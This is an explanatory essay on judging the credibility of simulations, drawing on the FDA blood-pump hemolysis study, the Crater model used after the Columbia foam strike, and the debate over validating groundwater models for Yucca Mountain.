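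Agreement with the blood measurements was weak evidence for a model, because repeated tests at the same condition varied so much that their standard deviation was between 58% and 133% of the mean. At the noisiest condition, even a prediction of no damage would have counted as accurate. The measured levels at four of the six conditions also didn't differ significantly from one another, so a model that predicted roughly the right overall level could match most of them. An error of a factor of ten was still strong evidence against a model.

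A manufacturer that compared only hemolysis would have picked participant 1's model as the best. But that model could mislead the manufacturer about whether a new blade shape would damage less blood, because the answer depends on how the shape changes the stress, and the stress comes from a poor flow calculation. A constant that offset the error for the old blades might not do so for the new ones. In a poster on the study, *Comparison of Interlaboratory Computational Simulations of Flow and Blood Damage*, Ponnaluri and colleagues therefore recommend validating intermediate quantities, such as pressure and velocity, as well as the final one.

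An accurate flow calculation does not guarantee an accurate hemolysis prediction either. Participant 4 predicted the pressure and nearly all the velocities well but got the level of hemolysis right at only two conditions. The power law used to calculate hemolysis from the flow can be wrong even when the flow is right, so a manufacturer has to test both the flow calculation and the power law.

Participants did better at predicting the ratio of hemolysis at one condition to hemolysis at another. In one group of five participants, 20 of 25 predicted ratios were within one standard deviation of the measured value. This makes sense because C cancels when one prediction is divided by another. Such ratios could help a designer who only needs to know which of two operating speeds damages blood less. But the measured levels were so similar at most conditions that a predicted ratio near one would often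 have been within one standard deviation. This part of the blind test is also weaker because the organisers worded their request ambiguously and had to infer, after seeing the submissions, which of two definitions each participant had used.

### Comparing a simulation with an imperfect measurement

Ponnaluri and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it was close enough to the measured mean. This rule does not distinguish error from the model's physics from error due to a coarse grid or an uncertain input. ASME's V&V 20 standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer provides a way to account for the effects of the grid and inputs.

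The analyst first calculates the comparison error, E = simulation − measurement. The simulation may differ from the true value because of the model's physics, its inputs and its numerical solution, and the measurement has an error of its own. So

E = model error + input error + numerical error − measurement error.

The analyst wants to know the model error but can calculate only E. For the other three, the best anyone can do is estimate their likely size, written as the standard uncertainties u_input, u_num and u_data. If these errors are independent of one another, they partly cancel on average, and their combined size is

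u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²).

The model error then probably lies between E − u and E + u.

Suppose a simulation predicts a pressure rise of 210 units and the measured value is 200, so E = 10. The numerical uncertainty is 3, the input uncertainty 4 and the measurement uncertainty 5. Then u = √(9 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.1, and the model error is probably between 3 and 17. The physics in the model seems to overpredict the pressure rise.

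If the errors follow a bell curve, a range of one u on either side has only about a 68% chance of containing the model error. Doubling the margin raises the chance to about 95% but widens the range to between −4 and 24, which includes zero. An analyst who needs to be confident that the model is at fault would first want a better measurement or a finer grid.

Suppose E had been 5, which is less than u. The model error could then easily be anything from about −2 to 12. Such a result means only that the comparison was too crude to detect an error. People sometimes call it agreement within the uncertainty, but a sloppier experiment makes that agreement easier to achieve.

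A simulation of the transitional nozzle flow might predict a central jet speed 30% above the laboratories' average. With a measurement uncertainty of 60%, and ignoring other uncertainties, the prediction could be anywhere from 30% too low to 90% too high. After the laboratories matched their inlet disturbances and reduced the uncertainty to 15%, the range would be 15% to 45% too high, so the modeller would have a fault to look for.

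The formula covers only the uncertainties that someone has thought to include. In the pump study, the laboratories measured velocity in a salt solution with a constant viscosity and hemolysis in blood, whose viscosity changes with the flow. When Ponnaluri and colleagues published their results, nobody had measured how much this difference affects the flow in the pump.

### How much evidence a decision needs

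Both benchmark studies helped to shape ASME's V&V 40, the standard for medical devices. It ties the amount of evidence to the risk of a wrong decision, as does the FDA's guidance. A manufacturer first states the context of use, then rates the *model influence*, the weight of the simulation against other evidence such as bench, animal or clinical tests, and the *decision consequence*, the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Pathmanathan adds that the rating for decision consequence should consider how likely the harm is as well as how severe.

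Two companies could use the same pump simulation differently. One simulates ten rotor shapes, picks the three that seem gentlest, and tests those on blood before going further. If the simulation is wrong, the company may miss the best shape, but the blood tests should still catch a harmful one. The other company wants to skip the blood tests and submit the simulated hemolysis as its only evidence, so the simulation would strongly influence the decision and a mistake could injure patients. A simulation as good as participant 4's might be adequate for the first company, although the study compared operating conditions of one pump, not different designs. None of the 24 submissions would justify the second company's plan.

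The manufacturer next uses the risk rating to plan its evidence. It lists *credibility factors*, the aspects of the evidence that affect how convincing it is, and sets out levels of rigor for each. For the number of physical samples in a validation experiment, the levels might be one sample, several samples, and enough for a statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify the middle level. The manufacturer then explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient, and the FDA recommends asking for its feedback before the work begins. Like a blind prediction, setting goals in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. However, a manufacturer that misses some of its goals may still argue that the evidence is good enough.

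The guidance covers more kinds of evidence than V&V 40, which assumes that manufacturers will validate a model with controlled bench tests. Bench tests suit questions such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, because measuring the heating inside patients would be very difficult. They are unsuitable for a simulated clinical trial, in which a company models a device in a population of virtual patients, so the guidance allows a comparison with data from the real population, without a separate check of each virtual patient. The guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models but applies to the physics-based parts of a hybrid model.

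ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) was still the current edition of V&V 40 in June 2026, and the FDA's guidance has been final since 16 November 2023. In a separate talk, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), Pathmanathan noted that a manufacturer can follow the guidance by following V&V 40. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) adds a worked example, applying the framework to part of a knee implant to find which size a manufacturer should put through fatigue testing. In August 2026 the engineering company SimuTech Group (2026) announced an open-access handbook, edited under the leadership of the V&V 40 subcommittee, with a chapter on simulating blood pumps.

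The FDA's guidance does not set a required level of credibility for any type of submission. Pathmanathan attributes this to the guidance having to cover every kind of device and every physics-based model. As a result, a company can't look up how accurate its hemolysis prediction must be, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same evidence. A fixed limit would be easier to apply, but it would treat a company that later tests its pumps on blood the same as one that doesn't.

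## The Columbia foam strike and a model used outside its tests

The FDA asked for predictions of flows that its laboratories could measure. In January 2003, engineers at NASA and its contractors had to predict the damage to the space shuttle Columbia, already in orbit, and had no measurements to check their predictions against.

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck its left wing. Engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage, and managers decided the strike did not threaten the shuttle's safety. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a breach in its leading edge, and Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people aboard. The fullest account of the engineers' analysis is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

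### A formula fitted to small pieces

Heat-resistant tiles covered the shuttle's underside, and Crater estimates how deeply a piece of debris will dig into one. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for the pits that micrometeoroids make. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the shuttle's tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ_tile^(1/6))

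Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. S and ρ_tile are the strength and density of the tile. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments, so Crater is partly physics and partly a fit to data. If V* stays the same, a piece twice as long and twice as wide causes damage twice as deep.

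Engineers compared Crater with tests in which they dropped ice on tiles (1978) or used pieces of sprayed-on foam (1979 and 1999). No test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches, slightly more than a golf ball, and each hit a single tile instead of a group of tiles like those on the shuttle. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed that one could ever hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the tested limits with the foam that struck Columbia:

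| Property of the debris | Tested limits | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam was within the limits for speed, density and proportions but had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. During the flight, the engineers used a ratio of 640 because the larger of their two estimates from the launch film was 1,920 cubic inches. The foam's diameter was only three times the limit, but volume is the better guide to the danger because a piece's energy at a given speed and density is proportional to its volume.

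### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

A Boeing engineer ran Crater over the weekend after the launch. The engineer had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. Damage that deep would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry, which could burn through it.

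The team assessing the strike had two reasons to expect less damage than Crater predicted. The model had overestimated the depth of holes in tests, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". It also left out the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer part.

The strong bottom layer is a sound physical reason to expect shallower damage, though it doesn't show how much shallower. The argument from the tests is weak. Crater overestimated the damage from pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but outside the tested range the size of a model's error can change, and an overestimate can become an underestimate.

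The threshold speed V* shows how this could happen. According to the team's briefing slide, it varies with the size of the debris and is about 200 feet per second for a piece of 3 cubic inches. The team estimated that the foam hit at 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees, so its speed perpendicular to the surface was at most about 257 feet per second, or 57 feet per second above the threshold for the small piece. If the threshold for a large block were 100 feet per second instead of 200, the excess would be 157 and the predicted depth would nearly double.

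Photographs of the wing could have settled much of this. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, asked for them and warned that without them the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". On 22 January, NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to photograph Columbia in orbit, but cancelled the request within 90 minutes.

The team's slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the huge difference in volume appeared only at the bottom. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information cited by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, suggested that "Irrelevance of Two Models" would have been a better heading.

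### The leading edge

Crater applies only to tile, but the wing's leading edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle composite. The team used a similar formula for this material. Engineers had developed that formula to help designers choose the thickness of the panels, not to judge damage during a flight, and had checked it in 1984 against impacts by ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long.

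According to this formula, debris that hit at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel. In one scenario from a separate analysis of the foam's path, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, which implied a hole. But the team judged that, because foam is less dense than ice, it would not penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge.

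The foam block that hit Columbia was about 22 times as heavy as an ice cylinder. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but the block had more than 500 times the cylinder's volume. The block would have spread its force over a larger area, so the damage need not have been 22 times as great. Still, the foam's low density was not a good reason to expect the panel to survive.

### Firing foam at a wing

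After the accident, some people still doubted that foam could break a leading-edge panel. Investigators tested this at the Southwest Research Institute with a nitrogen-powered gun that had been used to study bird strikes on aircraft. They gave it a 35-foot barrel and loaded it with blocks of the same type of foam, each weighing 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg). They fired at panels taken from other shuttles. These panels had flown about as many missions as Columbia's and were mounted on a support that matched the structure of its wing. Investigators hit each panel only once, because hidden damage from one shot could have affected the result of the next.

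The first of these panels cracked. The Los Angeles Times' *Foam Test Shows Impact Doomed Columbia* (2003) put the crack at 3 inches, while the investigators' final report gives 5.5 inches. The crack alone probably would not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. On 7 July, according to the journalist Graham Warwick, the testers fired a foam block at panel 8, the most likely site of the strike on Columbia. The block hit at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, and the testers were surprised when it punched a hole about 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 cm).

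Both blocks weighed about the same and hit at nearly the same speed, but the investigators had turned the second one so that a full edge struck the panel. They had also surrounded the panel with real panels instead of fiberglass ones. Details like these affected whether the foam cracked the panel or made a large hole in it, so a simple formula for the damage is hard to trust.

The test shows that foam could cause a breach of this kind, but not that every such strike would make a hole. The investigators aimed where they expected the greatest load, and at a steeper angle than the 21 degrees the engineers had considered. The wreckage and the data from Columbia's sensors independently pointed to panel 8.

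The investigators had also fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door, and it did little damage at shallow angles. Foam would have hit the door at about 5 degrees, so its speed directly into the tiles would have been only about 65 feet per second. The engineers may therefore have been right to doubt Crater's prediction for tile. But their argument from small test pieces was poor, and the foam had hit the leading edge rather than tile.

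### Going beyond the validation domain

Predicting the damage from a 2-cubic-inch piece of foam that hits a single tile at a tested speed is interpolation, because the tests cover conditions on either side of this case. Interpolation is usually the safest way to use a fitted model, but it can fail if the behaviour changes abruptly between two test points. The flow in the FDA's nozzle changed this way when a 10% rise in the Reynolds number made a smooth jet break up.

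Extrapolating to a larger piece is riskier. Suppose engineers test pieces from half an inch to an inch across. In one formula the depth of damage is proportional to the diameter, and in another it is proportional to the diameter to the power of 1.3. If both give the same depth at one inch, they differ by only 19% at half an inch. Scatter in the tests could easily hide that difference, leaving no strong reason to prefer either formula. At six inches, however, the second formula predicts damage 71% deeper than the first.

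The physical process may also change, and then neither formula would apply. A small piece digs into one tile, but a 20-inch block can press on several at once and on the structure beneath them. Extrapolating to higher speeds can cause a similar problem, since foam that flattens at one speed might shatter at a higher one.

Extrapolation is more reasonable when engineers know that the same mechanism governs the new case. The flow pattern in a long, smooth pipe depends on the Reynolds number. If the pipe is ten times as wide and the same fluid moves at a tenth of the speed, the number and the pattern stay the same, even if nobody has tested a pipe that wide. Crater's users had no comparable theory connecting a golf-ball-sized piece with a block 400 times larger. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI performance beyond the tasks that anyone has measured need a similar reason to expect the trend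 to continue.

A model applied to a different material can calculate a quantity that is irrelevant to how that material fails. Debris digs into tile, so it makes sense to calculate the depth of the hole. A carbon panel fails when the load across the impact area creates stresses that break it. Walker (2003), in *Impact Modeling*, a report for the investigation, found no simple theory of damage for these panels like the one for tile. More tests on tile would have improved Crater's predictions of damage to tile, but they would have revealed little about when a panel breaks.

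The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based computer models of debris impacts. Existing programs that calculate how materials deform could handle more sizes and materials than Crater, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this work because comparing their results with tests would take time. These programs also have validation domains, since they depend on measured material properties and on rules for when a material breaks. In the first test on a carbon panel, a rib failed at a lower stress than the investigators' models had predicted.

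### NASA's credibility scores

NASA also responded to the accident by writing a standard for its models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. It issued an interim version in December 2006 and the first full edition in July 2008. The main goal was to make sure that the credibility of results "is properly conveyed to those making critical decisions" (NASA, 2006). NASA approved the current revision, 7009B, on 5 March 2024, and has since added guidance on artificial intelligence models to the accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026).

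The 2008 edition scores credibility on eight factors:

- verification
- validation
- the quality of the input data
- the uncertainty of the results
- the robustness of the results, meaning how sensitive they are to changes in the inputs and assumptions
- the model's history of use
- the management of the model and its changes
- the qualifications of the people who build and use it

Later revisions updated the assessment. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the company Validas, scores in the current revision run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For validation, a 4 means all the model's outputs agree well with data from the real system across its full range of operation.

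Crater would score differently for different uses. Several sets of tests supported its use for small debris hitting a tile. For Columbia's foam, it would probably score 0 or close to 0 on validation. It would also score badly on history of use, because nobody had used it before to assess a shuttle in orbit, and on operator qualifications, because the operator had run it only twice. An average of all eight scores could hide these weaknesses, so a manager needs to see each score.

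One objection to such scores is that they can become paperwork, and NASA already had plenty of that before the accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater. The team's slide listed the volumes of the foam and the test pieces, so a low validation score on the same slide could also have gone unnoticed.

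Defenders of the standard can reply that it does more than score models. NASA requires each programme to define criteria for accepting a model, and an official with delegated technical authority must approve them. If a model falls short, someone has to justify relying on it. This is a good reply if the official is independent and can delay a decision. In 2003, shuttle managers said that the strike posed no safety problem before any analysis began. A low score for Crater would have given an independent official grounds to insist on photographs, but those managers could have ignored the score.

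## Groundwater, nuclear waste and the claim that validation is impossible

The engineers who assessed the strike on Columbia had no tests on large pieces of foam, but investigators could run those tests afterwards. For some predictions, nobody can run such a test. The US government considered Yucca Mountain, a dry ridge in Nevada, as the site of the country's first underground repository for high-level radioactive waste. The waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so the Department of Energy used models to forecast how much radioactive material would escape ten thousand years from now.

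Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), two earth scientists and a philosopher, argued in *Science* that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of any natural system. Their paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, took many of its examples from Yucca Mountain.

### What the models had to show

Water is the most likely carrier of buried nuclear waste. Flint, Flint and colleagues write in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain* that the site is attractive because it gets little rain and has a thick *unsaturated zone*, the rock above the water table, where water only partly fills the pores. How much radioactive material gets out, and when, depends largely on how much water reaches the waste and on the route and speed it takes down to the water table.

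Government agencies wanted assurance that the models were right. A federal appeals court had already ruled against the government in 1986 because the government had not checked the reliability of a model it used to set emission limits for power plants. That same year, the Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition was similar. These definitions set a higher standard than the engineering definition, in which validation means determining only how accurate a model is for an intended use. The 1994 argument was about validation in the stronger sense.

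### The argument

Oreskes and colleagues start from the Latin root of "verify", which means "true". To verify a statement is to show that it is true, and they hold that this is possible only in a *closed system*, such as arithmetic, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. Everyday life is not a closed system, as their example shows. A woman says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay home and write. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere, but it did not allow for such an event.

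A model of real rock is open in the same way, partly because its inputs are incomplete. A hydrologist needs to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point but can measure this only at a few boreholes. Each measurement covers a small volume, while a block in the model may be metres to kilometres across, and the relation between the two is uncertain. Drilling more holes helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes can change the flow and knowing the rock completely would require digging it all up.

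The data also rest on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached chemical equilibrium with the water around them, because they lack data on how fast the reactions go, but many rocks contain evidence that this assumption is wrong. Even a measurement of a mineral's composition relies on corrections for interference inside the instrument.

Philosophers call such extra assumptions *auxiliary hypotheses*, and they make a failed prediction hard to interpret. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, gives the example of Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, the stars should seem to shift between summer and winter. Astronomers looked for a shift and found none, so many rejected the theory. The theory was right about the Earth's motion, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were fairly close and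 that their instruments could detect the shift.

A successful prediction does not prove that a groundwater model is correct. A correct model will produce water levels that match the measured ones, but an incorrect model may match them too. Concluding from a match that the model is correct is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. Similarly, if a woman stays home to write whenever it rains, finding her at home writing does not prove that it is raining, because she may have decided to work in spite of good weather.

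A match between a model and observations proves little because other models might match them too. Earth scientists call this nonuniqueness and philosophers call it underdetermination. For instance, before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they could explain the similar fossil animals of Africa and South America either by continental drift or by land bridges that had since vanished. A match can also come from two errors that cancel, as may have happened in the best prediction of blood damage in the FDA's pump study. According to Oreskes and colleagues, modellers often cannot tell when this has happened.

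Finally, a model that fits the past may fail in the future. An input error too small to affect the fit over a few decades can produce a large deviation over thousands of years. The system can also change, and the geology of a repository site will almost certainly change over the life of the repository.

Their objection extends to code verification. They accept that comparing a program with an exact solution is a critical step, but they would call it "benchmarking", because people use programs on problems that go beyond the known solutions. The method of manufactured solutions partly answers this objection because it can test every term in the equations, but a correct program may still solve equations that do not describe the rock.

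### Two aquifers with the same water levels

A simple aquifer shows how serious nonuniqueness can be. Suppose that rain soaks into the ground between a river and a groundwater divide 1,000 metres away. A divide is like the ridge of a roof, with water flowing away from it on both sides. Hydrologists describe the aquifer with three quantities:

- *recharge*, R, the depth of water that reaches the aquifer each year
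- *transmissivity*, T, a measure of how easily water passes through the aquifer's full thickness
- *head*, the height to which water rises in a well, here measured from the level of the river

If the water levels are steady, all the water that enters between the divide and a point x metres away must flow past that point. For each metre of riverbank, this flow is R × x. Darcy's law, the standard rule for flow through porous rock, makes the flow equal to T times the slope of the head. The slope is therefore R × x / T, and adding it up over the whole distance L from the divide to the river gives

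head at the divide = R L² / (2T).

With R = 0.1 m a year, L = 1,000 m and T = 5,000 m² a year, the calculated head at the divide is 10 m. A modeller who measures a head of 10 m in a well there has a perfect match.

Doubling both R and T leaves the head at the divide at 10 m, because R and T affect it only through their ratio. The same is true everywhere else in the aquifer, so head measurements from even a hundred wells could not distinguish the two models.

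The two models predict different speeds for a contaminant. Suppose that the aquifer is 50 m thick in both and that pores make up 20% of its volume. The water moves at a speed of R × x / (50 × 0.2), so doubling the recharge doubles the speed. A contaminant that enters halfway between the divide and the river takes 69 years to reach the river in the first model and 35 years in the second. If a regulator requires at least 50 years, the site meets the requirement only under the first model.

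The two models also give different forecasts if conditions change. Suppose farmers start to irrigate the land, which adds 0.1 m of recharge a year. The head at the divide rises to 20 m in the first model but only to 15 m in the second. A modeller who had chosen between the models by fitting past water levels would have no basis for either forecast.

Measuring the flow into the river would show which model is right about R and T, because the aquifer delivers 100 cubic metres of water a year to each metre of riverbank in the first model and 200 in the second. The travel time would still be uncertain. If pores make up 10% of the volume instead of 20%, the water moves twice as fast, but the heads and the flow into the river stay the same. The modeller would also need to time a tracer through the aquifer or date the water, and the result might not hold for a different path through the rock.

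Oreskes and colleagues claim that more than one model always fits the available data. The aquifer example supports this claim, but it also shows that well-chosen measurements can rule out the alternatives that matter most to a decision. Modellers can easily choose what to measure in this example because the formula shows which quantities the heads leave undetermined, but in a model with thousands of inputs they may not know what to measure.

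### Confirmation instead of validation

Oreskes and colleagues think that observations can *confirm* a model, meaning they make it more probable without proving it, and do not conclude that models are useless. More observations, and more varied ones, confirm a model more strongly. They therefore disagree with a group of researchers writing for Sandia and the nuclear regulator who called it a waste of resources to test a model under conditions that don't matter for meeting the regulations. A model that also works in unfamiliar conditions is more likely to have the right physics, and a failure there shows the model's limits.

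Confirmation comes in degrees, because most models match some of the data and not the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz prefer grades such as "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor", because these prompt people to ask what the standard was. They would grade a model only relative to the data, to other models of the site and to what experience suggests. The word "validated" encourages a yes-or-no answer, and modellers seem to prefer yes. They had never seen the statement "the empirical data invalidate this model" in a paper. The Sandia group even described the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance.

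They see the main value of models as *heuristic*, meaning that models help people decide what to investigate next. In the aquifer, a modeller could vary R and T, notice that the travel time depends on R, which cannot be determined from the heads, and tell the client to measure the river. They advise scientists to use models to challenge existing ideas, and to be suspicious if asked to validate a result chosen in advance.

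They extend their conclusion beyond the earth sciences in a single sentence, saying they have "no doubt" that it also applies to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They offer no separate argument for this.

### How groundwater forecasts turned out

Hydrologists had begun to collect a track record for their models, which is the only way to show how often models are wrong, since logic can show only that they might be. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) used case histories from the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California. They concluded that calibration gives a nonunique answer and that validation is "a futile objective". In *Ground-water models*, an editorial published the next year, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) added that the public takes "validated" to mean correct,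 whatever caveats the modeller attaches.

The US Geological Survey, which employed the two hydrologists, told its staff in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) to adopt the terms they had suggested, such as "history matching" and "model evaluation". It also conceded that changing the words would not alter how much confidence a model deserves.

The most direct evidence comes from *post-audits*, which compare a published forecast with what happened once the forecast period is over. Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits of groundwater models in 1992. Oreskes and colleagues report that none of the five models had predicted the future accurately, despite good matches with past data. Some modellers had misunderstood how the system worked, and others had not foreseen changes to it. Several had also calibrated their models on records too short to cover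 the natural range of conditions.

Five failures out of five is striking, but the sample is small. If 45% of all groundwater forecasts were accurate, five chosen at random would still all fail about one time in twenty. The tally also depends on what counts as accurate, since a 20% error might be acceptable for some purposes but not others. Oreskes and colleagues give neither a threshold for accuracy nor the size of the errors.

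Oreskes notes that the models in Konikow's post-audit work typically failed because of unexpected changes in the forces acting on the system, often human ones such as pumping, irrigation and urban growth. An auditor can check this by rerunning the old model with the actual pumping. If the model then gives the right water levels, its representation of the rock was adequate and the forecast of human behaviour was wrong. Someone who relied on the original forecast would have been misled either way.

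Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, tried to estimate how often modellers use the wrong conceptual model. He defines a *surprise* as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and estimates from limited data that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses. The true share of wrong conceptual models could be higher, since analysts who collect no new data can't find surprises. But the estimate also implies that in most analyses the data collected did not invalidate the conceptual model. Bredehoeft recommends collecting as many kinds of data as possible and being ready to change the model. He warns that the problem is worse for long-term predictions.

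Researchers had a surprise of this kind at Yucca Mountain. Water can move through the mountain's rock slowly, through tiny pores in the solid part (the matrix), or through fractures. According to *Evolution of the conceptual model of unsaturated zone hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, researchers once believed that water would flow in the fractures only where the matrix was saturated, and that some of the water would be diverted sideways.

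Borehole measurements and analyses of temperatures and pockets of trapped water then indicated that more water was entering the mountain than first estimated. Deep in the mountain, researchers also found isotopes from nuclear weapons tests, which suggests that some water had got there within decades. At the higher rates, the mechanisms for sideways diversion no longer applied. The calculated flow in one layer was also more than its matrix could carry, so water had to be moving down through fractures in the rock meant to hold the waste.

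In the aquifer example, too, a higher rate of recharge shortened the travel time. A safety case that relied on the early concept could have been badly wrong even if its equations and code were perfect. The change shows that investigators can sometimes find a conceptual error before anyone buries waste. It does not show that the repository would have been unsafe, because safety also depends on the waste containers and on what happens to the radioactive material as it travels. In *Questioning the conceptual model*, Harper (2022) calls the dispute over the site one of the most contentious in the history of geoscience, though he cites two other geoscientists who say the project was halted largely because of political and social objections.

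### Forecasts that nobody can check

Oreskes later shifted her attention from the word "validation" to the value of prediction. In a 1998 paper, she proposed that scientists talk about evaluating models instead of validating them. She also observed that many scientists know the limits of their models but describe the results confidently in public. In 2001, she and Belitz suggested revising a model as observations come in, instead of accepting or rejecting it.

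In her chapter on quantitative models, Oreskes asks where science has predicted well. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute because it involves only three bodies, whose sizes barely change and whose motions repeat. Weather is chaotic, but the US National Weather Service makes about 10 million forecasts a year and can learn quickly from its mistakes. A waste repository is also a complicated system, but its ten-thousand-year future will happen only once, so modellers can't learn from repeated forecasts as meteorologists do.

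Even a good record of prediction does not guarantee that a model is right. Astronomers had kept adding circles to Ptolemy's Earth-centred system to make it fit observations, and it predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's system did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which adding processes makes a model seem more realistic but makes it harder to tell whether a test of it means anything. Each new process needs input values, each of which is uncertain. She cites a 1973 analysis of models of how radioactive substances move through ecosystems. As the models gained variables, their systematic error fell, but the uncertainty from measuring the inputs accumulated.

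She therefore separates short-term predictions from long-term forecasts, because people can compare only the short-term ones with events and use the results to improve a model. By this standard, the ten-thousand-year forecast for Yucca Mountain has very little scientific value. She accepts that it may have practical value, since a high predicted release could lead engineers to change the design or even stop the project.

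Forecasts can also do harm if people take them too literally. In 1997 the National Weather Service gave the town of Grand Forks, North Dakota, two outlooks for the spring flood, 47.5 and 49 feet, each based on an assumption about the weather. Local officials treated the numbers as facts, and the town prepared for a crest of up to 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused $1–2 billion in damage. Oreskes would prefer scientists to describe the likely results of different choices, including the worst case. This is sensible advice, but it still requires prediction, because a scientist can't tell a town what will happen if it builds a higher levee without predicting how high the water might go.

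### Accurate enough for a stated use

Engineers can answer the 1994 argument by saying that they never claimed to prove a model true, only to measure how accurate it is. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) judge that engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence. They consider validation the major bottleneck, but one that engineers can work on by quantifying the uncertainty of the inputs.

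Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, makes the same reply for ecology. He considers a model validated if it is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller must say beforehand what the model is for, how accurate it has to be and under what conditions. Rykiel thinks ecologists' most common mistake is leaving out the criteria. He also points out that dictionaries list "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, so replacing one with the other gains nothing unless people agree on technical meanings.

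His definition works well for the aquifer. Suppose the requirement is to predict the head in existing wells to within half a metre under the present rainfall. Both models meet it, so a water company could use either one. If the requirement is instead to predict the travel time to within 20%, neither model has been shown to meet it, because the well data do not test predictions of travel time.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated a reply like this. The Sandia group asked only that a model be "adequate" for complying with the regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues respond that the regulations may be inadequate. They also quote the hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang, who suggested modifying a performance requirement if no model could meet it, and they ask who decides what is acceptable. These are good questions for a regulator, but they apply equally to a bridge or a heart valve. They do not prevent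 anyone from finding out whether a model meets a requirement once it has been set.

The repository is a harder case for Rykiel's definition. He says a modeller must validate a model again when its context changes. Over ten thousand years the climate and the rock may both change, and nobody can take the measurements that a new validation would need. By his rules, a modeller could validate parts of a Yucca Mountain model for present conditions but not the forecast that the safety case depends on, which brings him close to Oreskes's position.

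Hydrologists have also disputed whether models can be validated. Andréassian (2023) reviews thirty years of this debate in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, starting with a reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft by Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues. De Marsily and his colleagues argued that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously disputes, and on Darcy's law, which works in a huge number of cases. The shape of the aquifer and the values of its parameters remain uncertain, but modellers can build confidence in these by predicting data not used for calibration. Konikow and Bredehoeft still objected to the word "valid" but agreed that post-audits were useful.

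The aquifer example exposes a weakness in de Marsily's reply. Both models conserve mass and obey Darcy's law exactly, so the fact that those principles are sound is no reason to trust one travel time over the other. Confidence has to come from the new data, and more water-level measurements from the same aquifer under the same conditions would add almost no confidence.

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš had proposed harder tests in 1986. In the easiest, a modeller calibrates a model on one period and tests it on another. A more demanding test uses contrasting periods, such as wet years for calibration and dry years for testing. The hardest also moves the model to a neighbouring river basin. A test on contrasting periods could distinguish the two aquifer models, as the irrigation did, if the modeller knew how much the recharge had changed between the periods. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he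 had expected modellers to avoid his tests because they knew their models would not pass.

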